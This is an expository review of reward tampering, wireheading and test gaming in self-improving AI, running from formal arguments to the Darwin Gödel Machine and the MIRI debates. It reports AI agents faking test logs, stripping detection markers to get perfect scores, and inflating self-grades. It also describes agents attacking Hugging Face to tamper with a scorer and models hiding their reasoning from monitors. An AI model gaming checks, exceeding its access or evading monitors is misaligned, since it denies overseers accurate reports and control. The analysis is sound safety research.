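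Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each decision to whatever it can affect, and onwards to the reward. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through a given object to the reward, the agent cannot increase its reward by changing that object. If there is such a chain, tampering with the object may be worthwhile, but the diagram alone cannot show whether it is.

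In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both to +1 and collects everything.

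One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its plans using its current reward function, an idea Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. If the agent also predicts how a new reward function would change its behaviour, it acts like the realistic agent. It doesn't touch the two squares, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

Alternatively, the agent can plan as if its current reward function would control all its later actions, even though it will not. It then has no reason to cause or prevent a change to that function. It doesn't use the two squares or avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. This agent is much like the ignorant agent, whose indifference seemed to be a fault when the danger was accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues say the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents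 or to let the user change it.

Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect it, for example, the agent might change it to persuade them that it was willing to cooperate. Both versions also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has later. The version that predicts its own changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

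Other remedies try to make the agent welcome feedback without manipulating it. The agent can treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. The designers must specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the user's intentions directly and so cannot learn the relationship from data. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may ignore a valid correction. It may also place too much value on information and interrogate the user by force.

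The agent can instead pursue the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Its actual behaviour then has no effect on its goal, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user. But it has to predict what would have happened under the safe policy, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in that case.

For observations, Everitt and colleagues recommend a form of Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as its input. The reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly even if their representation changes. One model might record 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function not updated for the change would encourage the opposite behaviour. Designers can avoid this by making the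 agent plan as if it will keep using its current model, which removes any incentive to change it.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that combining these remedies can remove any incentive for an agent to tamper with its reward, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They prefer this to encrypting or isolating the reward process, because a capable enough agent might get around most defences. With any of these remedies, designers must still work out what to reward.

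### An ambiguity that ordinary evidence cannot resolve

Everitt and colleagues asked how to design an agent that would not tamper with its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper if it had to learn its goal from rewards. An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, had described AIXI as eventually degenerating into "reward hijacking".

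Suppose people reward a robot whenever it cleans the floor. The robot might conclude that its goal is a clean floor, or that its goal is for the reward signal to arrive. As long as nobody interferes with the signal, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, because every reward the robot has received did arrive.

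The robot could test the hypotheses by sending itself a reward. Suppose cleaning earns 0.6 per step and the robot gives the second hypothesis, that its goal is the signal, a probability of only 1%. If its goal is a clean floor, spending one step on the experiment loses 0.6. If its goal is the signal, it can then collect 1 instead of 0.6 on each of its n remaining steps, for a gain of 0.4n. The experiment is worthwhile if 0.01 × 0.4n is greater than 0.99 × 0.6, which is true when n is at least 149. If the robot treats any signal it receives as its true reward, the experiment will also confirm the second hypothesis.

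Cohen and colleagues say their conclusion depends on a few assumptions, and the example shows why several of them are needed. The agent has to think of the second hypothesis and must not start out almost certain that it is false. It has to plan far enough ahead for the experiment to be worthwhile, and the experiment must not sacrifice much reward. The agent also needs a way to reach the reward signal. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the argument, notes that a system with very restricted actions might not have one, but that internet access could make many complex actions possible. Finally, the agent has to get past anyone who tries to stop it. Cohen and colleagues assume that an advanced agent could probably beat a weaker opponent at any winnable game.

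Several of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues discuss remove one of these conditions. A myopic agent cares only about rewards in the near future, so the experiment may never be worthwhile. An agent that imitates people does not maximise reward at all. A quantilizer chooses at random from the better actions in a set that people consider reasonably safe, where tampering should be rare. A risk-averse agent might avoid gambling on an uncertain goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from people's behaviour instead of a reward signal, although Everitt and Hutter had warned that an agent could tamper with this evidence too. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about all five. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

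The argument that an agent will wirehead is strongest for one that explicitly keeps hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans to maximise that reward. AIXI is such an agent by definition. A value reinforcement learning agent avoids this conclusion by treating the reward it receives as evidence of utility, not as utility itself, but only if the designers can supply the right prior.

### Reward as a training signal

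Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against expecting reinforcement learning to produce agents that care about reward. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward, whereas an agent that had come to value pizza would give up the reward to get the pizza.

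Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In a policy-gradient method, a neural network tries actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward determines the size and direction of the adjustment, but the network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it internally. He therefore describes reward as shaping the agent's thinking, not as a statement of what the agent wants.

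What the agent learns then depends on what it did during training. Suppose that cleaning earns the robot a reward of 0.6 and covering its camera earns 1, but that at first it covers the camera only once in a million attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of ever doing so. In the other 99.9% of cases, training strengthens only the behaviour that led to cleaning, and the higher reward for covering the camera has no effect. AIXI could predict the result of covering the camera and plan to do it without having tried it first.

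The protection could fail if the robot did cover the camera, because training would then strengthen that behaviour more than cleaning. With enough exploration, or if it already had a general tendency to look for shortcuts, the robot could learn to prefer tampering. Turner's argument undermines the claim that reinforcement learning must produce a reward optimizer, but it does not rule out that this could happen.

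In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. Critics accept his argument for some agents but say that an agent that plans by predicting its reward does optimise reward. Others recommend distinguishing the target of the training algorithm from the target of the policy it produces, since the algorithm may select for high reward while the policy pursues something else.

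Cohen and Turner can both be right, because they make different assumptions about how the agent works. Their disagreement matters most for systems that fall between these cases, such as a language model shaped by reinforcement learning that can also reason about how its training works. Some critics take reward hacking by language models as evidence that these systems do optimise reward. Exploiting a faulty test is not enough to meet Turner's definition, since the model might have learned that particular trick without optimising reward in general. Evidence that it optimises reward would have to show that it reliably chooses reward over the task when it can't have both.

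## Self-improvement by testing instead of proof, and the gaming of tests

Existing self-improving systems make a change, test it and keep it if the results are good enough, without requiring a proof. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but a system may be able to raise its test score without getting any better.

### What a test replaces

The laboratory parent could not approve its successor because it could not prove the premise "if the successor proves that a recipe is safe, then the recipe is safe". A parent that relies on tests needs only the premise "if the successor passes the tests, it is safe to build". The parent can act on this premise without proving it, because a record of good results may be reason enough. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, since the parent never has to infer a statement's truth from its provability.

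The new premise is often false. A successor that chooses a harmful recipe once in every 1,000 choices has about a 90% chance of passing 100 tests without a mistake, and about a 5% chance of passing 3,000. More tests reduce this kind of error if they resemble the successor's later work and nobody has selected the successor for passing them. Self-improving systems usually violate the second condition, because they produce many candidates and keep those that score well.

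Löb's theorem and wireheading are only indirectly linked, and none of the works discussed here derives wireheading from the theorem. The theorem limits what an agent can prove, while wireheading depends on what the agent maximises and whether it can interfere with the measure. Either problem can occur without the other. A Gödel machine that maximises its reward signal can soundly prove that it should fake the signal, and a robot that doesn't use proofs can wirehead by covering its camera. The problems become connected when designers who find proof too strict use tests instead, because a system can game a test.

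Designers also have reasons for giving up proof that are unrelated to Löb's theorem and would apply even if an agent could fully trust its own proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to a coding agent are beneficial. Even a new tool for running tests, which might seem certain to help, may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the agent's language model was trained.

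### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Gödel Agent was an early attempt to build something like a Gödel machine from a language model. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it works by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs. It can change both how it solves tasks and how it modifies itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also rewrites its own code, but it keeps an archive of earlier versions and tests each new one on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that gives the model instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model never changes. Each round has five steps:

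1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and those that already have many offspring are less likely.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents may go on to a larger set.
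5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive also keeps agents that score worse than their parents. Two such agents were ancestors of the best agent. A Gödel machine would have rejected both unless it could prove that they would eventually lead to something better.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. These results are from 2025 and do not indicate what such a system could do with current models.

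The scores that guided the search overstated the improvement somewhat. The best agent scored 38.0% on the small set of Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the small set was probably not much easier. A drop like this is normal when one picks the best of many noisy scores.

Most of the improvement still seems to have been real, because it carried over to a different language model and a different benchmark, which a trick that worked on only one benchmark would not have done. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with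 the best Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench against the starting agent's 20.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, to see whether self-modification mattered. Performance improved at first but soon levelled off. This supports their assumption that agents that program better are also better at improving themselves.

The system avoids paralysis because no agent has to approve its successor, and it avoids trust erosion because every generation faces the same tests. Both results depend on the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents, which the agents cannot change. Zhang and colleagues left it to future work to let the system modify the archive and the choice of parents.

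### Faked tests and missing markers

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes two cases in which the system gamed its checks. In one, an agent was supposed to run unit tests, short programs that check whether code works, but instead wrote a fake log showing that it had run them and that the code had passed. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated its changes as correct.

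Sakana AI counts this as hacking the reward function. It seems a weak example, because the benchmark has its own tests, and a false log would not by itself raise an agent's score. The false log mainly misled the agent that wrote it.

In the other, clearer case, the developers asked the system to fix this fault and scored agents on how rarely they invented tool results. The scoring function relied on special markers to detect invented results. Many of the new agents offered real solutions, but some removed the markers, against explicit instructions. The function could then no longer detect invented results, and one agent received a perfect score.

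Removing the markers was wireheading, because it interfered with how the score was computed. A cleaning robot would do the equivalent by taping a photograph over its camera. A search that keeps high-scoring agents will keep one that removed the markers whatever its reason, so the removal does not show that the agent cared about its score.

The developers caught this because the archive records every change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a part of the system that the agent cannot modify could evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary. This would protect the scoring code, but the test could still measure the wrong thing.

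### A program that is good only if rejected

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate can always be right if it is a program that always reaches a decision and the candidates can be any programs.

Their gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and accepts or rejects q. Each program has a true score, which need not be something that anyone can compute. The gate is sound if it accepts only candidates with a higher true score than p, and complete if it accepts all of them. (This is a different use of "sound" from the soundness of a theory.)

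For the proof, let a program's true score be 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let its score be 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that simply outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now let q be the following program:

"Run the gate on p and q. If the gate accepts q, output 0. If the gate rejects q, output 1."

The program q refers to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, which does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences, guarantees that such a program exists. There are only two possibilities:

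- The gate accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and has a score of 0, which is no better than p. The gate has accepted a candidate that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- The gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and has a score of 1, which is better than p. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The gate always reaches a decision, so it cannot be both sound and complete. The same argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another.

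Moser and colleagues say that their proof techniques are classical and that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. They present their contribution as a precise model of self-improvement with a gate. Their theorem depends on self-reference, as Löb's theorem does, but they do not use Löb's theorem and mention the Löbian obstacle only as related work.

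The result also holds in other cases. Even if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, instead of judging every candidate correctly, the task is impossible, because a program that produces the list can include a candidate like q. Using random numbers does not help if the gate must be right at least two thirds of the time for every candidate, because a program could work out the probability of each answer and always give the likelier one. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

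The theorems cover only fully automated gates, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automated process. The person could still judge incorrectly.

They also describe the theorem as a formal version of the claim that gaming the evaluator is unavoidable once a system can predict the evaluator's behavior. This overstates the result, because if the gate rejects q, it has missed a good program but has not been gamed. A gate can avoid accepting bad candidates by rejecting everything, but this brings back the problem of paralysis.

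A gate that requires a valid proof of improvement is a more useful design of this kind. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad candidate, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Proving that q is better than p requires proving that p does not output 1, which may be true because p runs forever. No sound proof system can prove this for every program that never outputs 1. The Gödel machine is such a gate. It would miss improvements even if it could trust its own proofs, so the Löbian obstacle is not the only reason that requiring proof is too strict.

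### What a time limit restores

Real tests have time limits. Moser and colleagues define a measured score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps and 0 otherwise. If the number of proposals is also limited, the gate can run each one up to the time limit and accept only a proposal that scores higher than the current program. It will find such a proposal if there is one.

The program q no longer causes a contradiction. Suppose the limit is a million steps. To produce its output, q has to run the gate, which has to run q for up to a million steps. So q cannot finish in time, and its measured score is 0. The gate rejects it, which is correct according to the measured score. But with more time q would have output 1, so the gate has still missed a true improvement.

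The guarantee therefore applies only to the measured score, and the true score can fall while the measured score rises. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens every time. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the true score is the number that a program solves, however long it takes. The measured score counts only the tasks it solves within the time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly for the test. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another:

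| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the test gives no credit for slow answers, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at first. This is not wireheading, since no program in the series refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate, and nothing interferes with the scoring.

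Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system learned when the longer evaluations would happen.

The example shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which similar things happened. In one, a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse. In another, models that wrote tasks and models that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Graders have also become more lenient when the work they were grading had not improved.

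A fault can also outlast the test that caused it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system that can modify its own procedure for making improvements. Researchers gave it misleading benchmark tasks, and it added an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark.

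Better tests help. On one coding agent, the project's own tests rejected 25.3% of revisions that changed its behaviour, while a suite found by automated search rejected 59.9%. The suite also rejected 4.0% of revisions that did not. Other methods rescore unchanged agents to measure noise in the scores, reserve some tasks for the final decision, or divide an overall allowance for error among successive updates.

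Dividing up an allowance creates a problem similar to trust erosion. Suppose designers want at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad update, however many updates there are. They could allow 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the next and so on. The allowance never runs out, but each update needs stronger evidence than the one before. The designers could avoid this by accepting a fixed risk per update, but the risk of accepting at least one bad update would then grow with the number of updates.

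### A model that grades its own work

The Darwin Gödel Machine received its benchmark scores from outside the system. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's reward is the grade it gives itself. They first proved that if an agent can always get the maximum reward of 1 by interfering with the measurement, and honest work gets an average reward of at most r, then interfering yields at least 1 − r more reward on average. If r is 0.2, the difference is at least 0.8.

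They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary supplied the accuracy score for summaries. Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the methods to which Turner's argument about reward applies. There were three conditions:

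- Control: the model does the task, and its reward is its accuracy.
- Honest: the model does the task and then grades itself, but its reward is still its accuracy.
- Selfgrade: the model does the task and then grades itself, and its reward is the grade.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the Control condition, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

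Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, but about 0.55 even in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward. The reward therefore seems to account for only about 0.37 of the 0.92, and the rest seems to come from overconfidence that the models showed anyway. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and close to zero or negative in the Honest one. Africa and Ting do not state how often they repeated each run, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

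Wireheading did not always stop a model from doing the task. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Its reward did not depend on correct answers, so it may have kept an ability it already had. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model might treat good work and high grades as two separate sources of reward.

This fits their definition of wireheading and the one used here, because the model controls how its reward is computed. But the experimenters gave the model that control, so it did not have to take it. A model will also produce a high grade by chance very early in training, whereas the robot's attempt to cover its camera was a one-in-a-million event. The result agrees with Turner's account, in which training strengthens whatever earned reward, and it does not require the model to understand where its reward comes from.

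Taking the grade out of the reward removed nearly all the inflation for film reviews, but less than half of it for summaries. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model might inflate its grades because it expects people to use them when deciding whether to deploy it.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

Larger models now find ways to cheat that nobody gave them. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts as cheating any improvement in results that comes from exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

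METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
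| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models. If a self-improving system used such a score to decide whether to accept a new version, and counted cheating as success, a version that only cheated more could look like a large improvement.

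Obtaining the answer a test expects, instead of working it out, is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the scorer still works as designed and correctly marks the answer as a match. Changing the scorer so that it accepts a wrong answer would be wireheading. The two need different remedies. Designers can prevent some reward hacking by hiding answers more carefully or measuring something better, but they can prevent wireheading only by making the scorer impossible for the model to influence or by changing the model's goals so that it no longer tries to.

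An incident in July 2026 involved both. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in August. The agents' most common motive for joining the attack, according to their written reasoning, was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, which would be ordinary reward hacking.

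The attack resembles the behavior Cohen and colleagues predicted, in which an advanced agent investigates where its reward comes from and then takes control of it. It does not cleanly confirm their prediction, because the agents may have learned to pursue high test scores without valuing reward in general, and the investigators studied transcripts from a single week.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, describes an experiment that comes closer to Turner's question of whether a model chooses reward over the task when it cannot have both. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model to hold certain beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew during its training.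 This is better evidence of reward-seeking than a model exploiting a test. But it concerns one model with implanted beliefs, and favouring what the grader rewards is not quite the same as giving up the task altogether for reward.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Rogero cites one study in which they generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and another in which they did so except for Anthropic's Claude models. In a third, more capable models cheated less. But the methods of cheating have become more sophisticated. Task difficulty may explain some of the difference in rates, since models that no longer cheat on standard tasks may start again on harder versions.

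Telling a model not to cheat has had little effect in some tests. In a 2025 METR experiment, a model cheated in 80% of attempts under the original instructions. The rate was 70% when the instructions added "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when they asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

Developers can also monitor the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. But if training penalises a model whenever the monitor detects cheating, the monitor becomes part of the score. Rogero reports that models trained this way can learn to hide their reasoning while still cheating.

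For this reason METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI had not trained against its written reasoning. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to evade detection. METR believes an ordinary evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

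## The dispute over practical relevance since 2013

Critics of MIRI's research argued as early as 2013 that real AI systems would not depend on proofs. The dispute began in June of that year, when Yudkowsky posted a draft of the tiling paper on LessWrong. The post drew 259 comments, according to the forum's reference page *Tiling Agents*, and several commenters asked why a theorem about provability should matter to anyone building AI.

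### The case for starting with proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs something like proof if it is going to rewrite itself many times. If it makes a billion rewrites, each with the same independent chance of ruining its goals, that chance must be no higher than one in 100 billion to keep the total risk to about 1%. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm a figure that low. With proofs, the risk does not build up in this way because it lies in axioms that all the rewrites share, so if the axioms are true, the billionth rewrite is as safe as the first.

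Yudkowsky wanted this standard only for certain rewrites, such as those that could change how an AI interprets its goals. He pointed out that these rewrites happen inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than the outside world. This partly answers the objection that nobody can prove much about the real world. But a proof that new code will calculate correctly does not show that acting on the calculation will have good results.

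Yudkowsky conceded that the agents in the paper were very unlike a realistic AI, but defended them by comparison with chess. He argued that a program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but that someone who couldn't describe even that program would be too confused about chess to build a practical one. He admitted that he could not be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

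A defender of the paper explained in the comments that it was meant as a start, addressing one precise difficulty in a simple model. It did not claim that the difficulty would block AI, or that anyone should build an AI on this model. Another comment in its defence granted that people might overcome the difficulty as a side effect of other work.

The most persistent critic asked why this model deserved attention rather than another. One could also, the critic said, model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions according to which scores lead to wins. If there were ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The critic thought it might be better to wait until people knew what advanced AI would look like.

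A defender replied that a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving its basic values would be welcome too. AIXI, though unrealistic, had already helped because it was precise enough for people to identify its flaws, including that it would seize control of its reward. The critic accepted that the paper was only a first step but wanted a reason to think it was a step towards the AI that people would build. The figure of ten billion was a guess, and very different designs may share the problem of relying on their own later reasoning. But the chess comparison does not answer the critic, because everyone already agreed on the rules of chess.

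### Learning and planning without a solution

Some commenters objected that AI systems already modify themselves whenever they learn, and Löb's theorem causes them no trouble. One reply was that learning is like entering a number into a calculator, which changes its memory but not its rules. The distinction between memory and rules is hard to make precise, because a machine with fixed rules can run a program that changes its own rules.

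A better reply was that the difficulty begins when an agent reasons about how it will change. Most learning programs update without doing this. A more sophisticated agent might gather information because it expects to make better decisions afterwards, and it then needs some reason to trust those decisions. So the objection shows that "self-modification" was a poor name for the problem, but doesn't remove it.

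People also plan ahead and change their habits without having solved the Löbian obstacle. One commenter imagined a weather forecaster who keeps improving the program on her computer. If we treat the forecaster and the computer as a single agent, that agent successfully modifies itself without meeting the obstacle. These examples suggest that a future AI could do the same.

The paper's defenders answered that people do not make billions of successive changes to their own reasoning. Evolution had to produce creatures that could predict their own behaviour fairly well, but not as reliably as so many rewrites would require. In a related LessWrong discussion, a defender asked a critic to imagine that someone had copied his brain into a computer, and that he tried to become superintelligent through billions of small edits while keeping his values. The defender expected the critic to end up with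 different values, stop functioning, or decide against most of the edits because he could not be confident enough in them.

If the copied brain gave up on most of the edits, that would be a kind of paralysis caused by ordinary caution, since the brain does not insist on proof. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that many rewrites require high reliability more than it supports the claim that proof is the way to get it.

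Another objection was that any capable AI would need to predict its own decisions in order to plan, so its developers would have to solve the Löbian obstacle anyway. Research on the obstacle would then make AI more capable without making it safer, and publishing the results might be unwise. A defender replied that people need a solution to build a safe AI but not to build a powerful one. An AI could become dangerous with no better self-prediction than people have. It could later solve the obstacle itself, and would then preserve whatever goals it had at the time, even if they had drifted from what its designers intended.

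### Logic against statistics

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met three sceptics of MIRI's strategy. They were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to a summary that MIRI (2014) published with the participants' approval, Steinhardt held that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Karnofsky expected people to do better on many of the hardest safety problems later, when more advanced AI tools could help. Yudkowsky doubted that enough time would remain by then.

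The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, suggests that Yudkowsky's position was less extreme than a preference for logic over statistics. He accepted that a safe AI could include a vision system trained by statistical learning, and he agreed that first-order logic, the kind used in PA, is a poor fit for the outside world. He wanted rigour in the parts that control the AI's actions and its rewrites of itself. For example, one might prove that a rewrite would not make the AI's probabilistic reasoning worse, without proving anything about the world it reasons about.

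His main complaint about statistical guarantees was that they apply only to cases like those already tested. If an AI behaves well 10,000 times and then becomes far more intelligent, the next case is not drawn from the same distribution. He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy because that is the only way it can make them smile. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it no longer has a reason to make people happy.

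Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. They argued that an AI that knew how to make people smile would need a detailed understanding of people and would hardly confuse happiness with a picture of a smile. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fully understand the difference, but the programmers would have misunderstood what it was trying to achieve.

In notes from a January 2014 conversation, also published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt suggested a more ordinary argument for safety research. People were relying more and more on autonomous systems, and badly engineered ones could do serious harm. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar argument, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs". This argument doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, so one can reject the case for studying the Löbian obstacle and still think AI safety matters.

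### Whether MIRI had oversold its results

A graduate student who worked on program verification made a more technical criticism in the related LessWrong discussion. Researchers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no algorithm can do so for every program. An AI could do the same by proposing only rewrites that are easy to check. For example, suppose a new program controls a heater. One can divide the possible temperatures into "cold", "normal" and "overheated", list every change between them that might occur, and confirm that none leads to "overheated". The check may reject some safe programs, but the AI can then propose another.

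A defender replied that this was a different problem. MIRI did not object to a method that missed some safe rewrites, and its own work began by requiring a proof for each rewrite. The Löbian obstacle arises when the new program will also accept further rewrites on the basis of proofs. The heater's controller never does this, so checking it requires no trust in later proofs. The reply seems right about the logic, but the student's practical point still holds, because designers may be able to avoid programs that accept further rewrites in this way.

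The student also found probabilistic reflection, the result by Christiano and his co-authors, interesting but thought that MIRI had oversold it. One of the result's authors agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance, and described his own contribution as plausibly but not obviously significant. He still thought the underlying question was important, and argued that no formal framework could yet capture an agent's reasoning that its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality. Another commenter answered that an AI could predict its own behaviour by rough extrapolation, as people do, so there was no urgent need for such a framework.

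In the discussion of the tiling paper, a defender had already conceded that real agents would probably not use logic in the paper's naive way. But the defender argued that using probabilities only weakened the proofs that self-trust was impossible, and that nobody had shown how to achieve it. This was fair in 2013. Logical induction later supplied a method, but its guarantees hold only in the limit.

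### Reviewers and MIRI's change of direction

Outside experts also assessed some of this research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that supported MIRI from 2016. One reviewer looked at an attempt to describe a proof system inside HOL, a logic used by proof-checking software, for use in programs that update themselves. The reviewer noted that the researchers did not seem to have built a working proof checker, which such programs would need. The reviewer classed the project as high-risk and high-reward because it was hard to say how far the methods could be applied in practice. MIRI agreed with this assessment and said that a follow-on project was under way.

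By the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's priorities had changed and it was moving into policy. Commenters asked how an organisation known for foundational research could make a difference there. The move is weak evidence about the Löbian obstacle's practical relevance, since an organisation might turn to policy because it thinks time is short, whatever it thinks of its earlier research. Work on tiling also continued elsewhere, mostly without Löb's theorem.

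### A fixed top level

In 2024 a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* proposed making the problem easier by keeping the top level of an AI's reasoning fixed. The learning procedure would never change, but it would be general enough to produce a very powerful AI. Designers could then study one procedure instead of an endless series of rewrites. The commenter thought this might be enough for an AI with a limited but decisive task, even if a theory of unrestricted self-improvement remained out of reach. He counted current deep learning as roughly this type of system, since people do not know what algorithm a trained network carries out, but the network does not fully rewrite itself.

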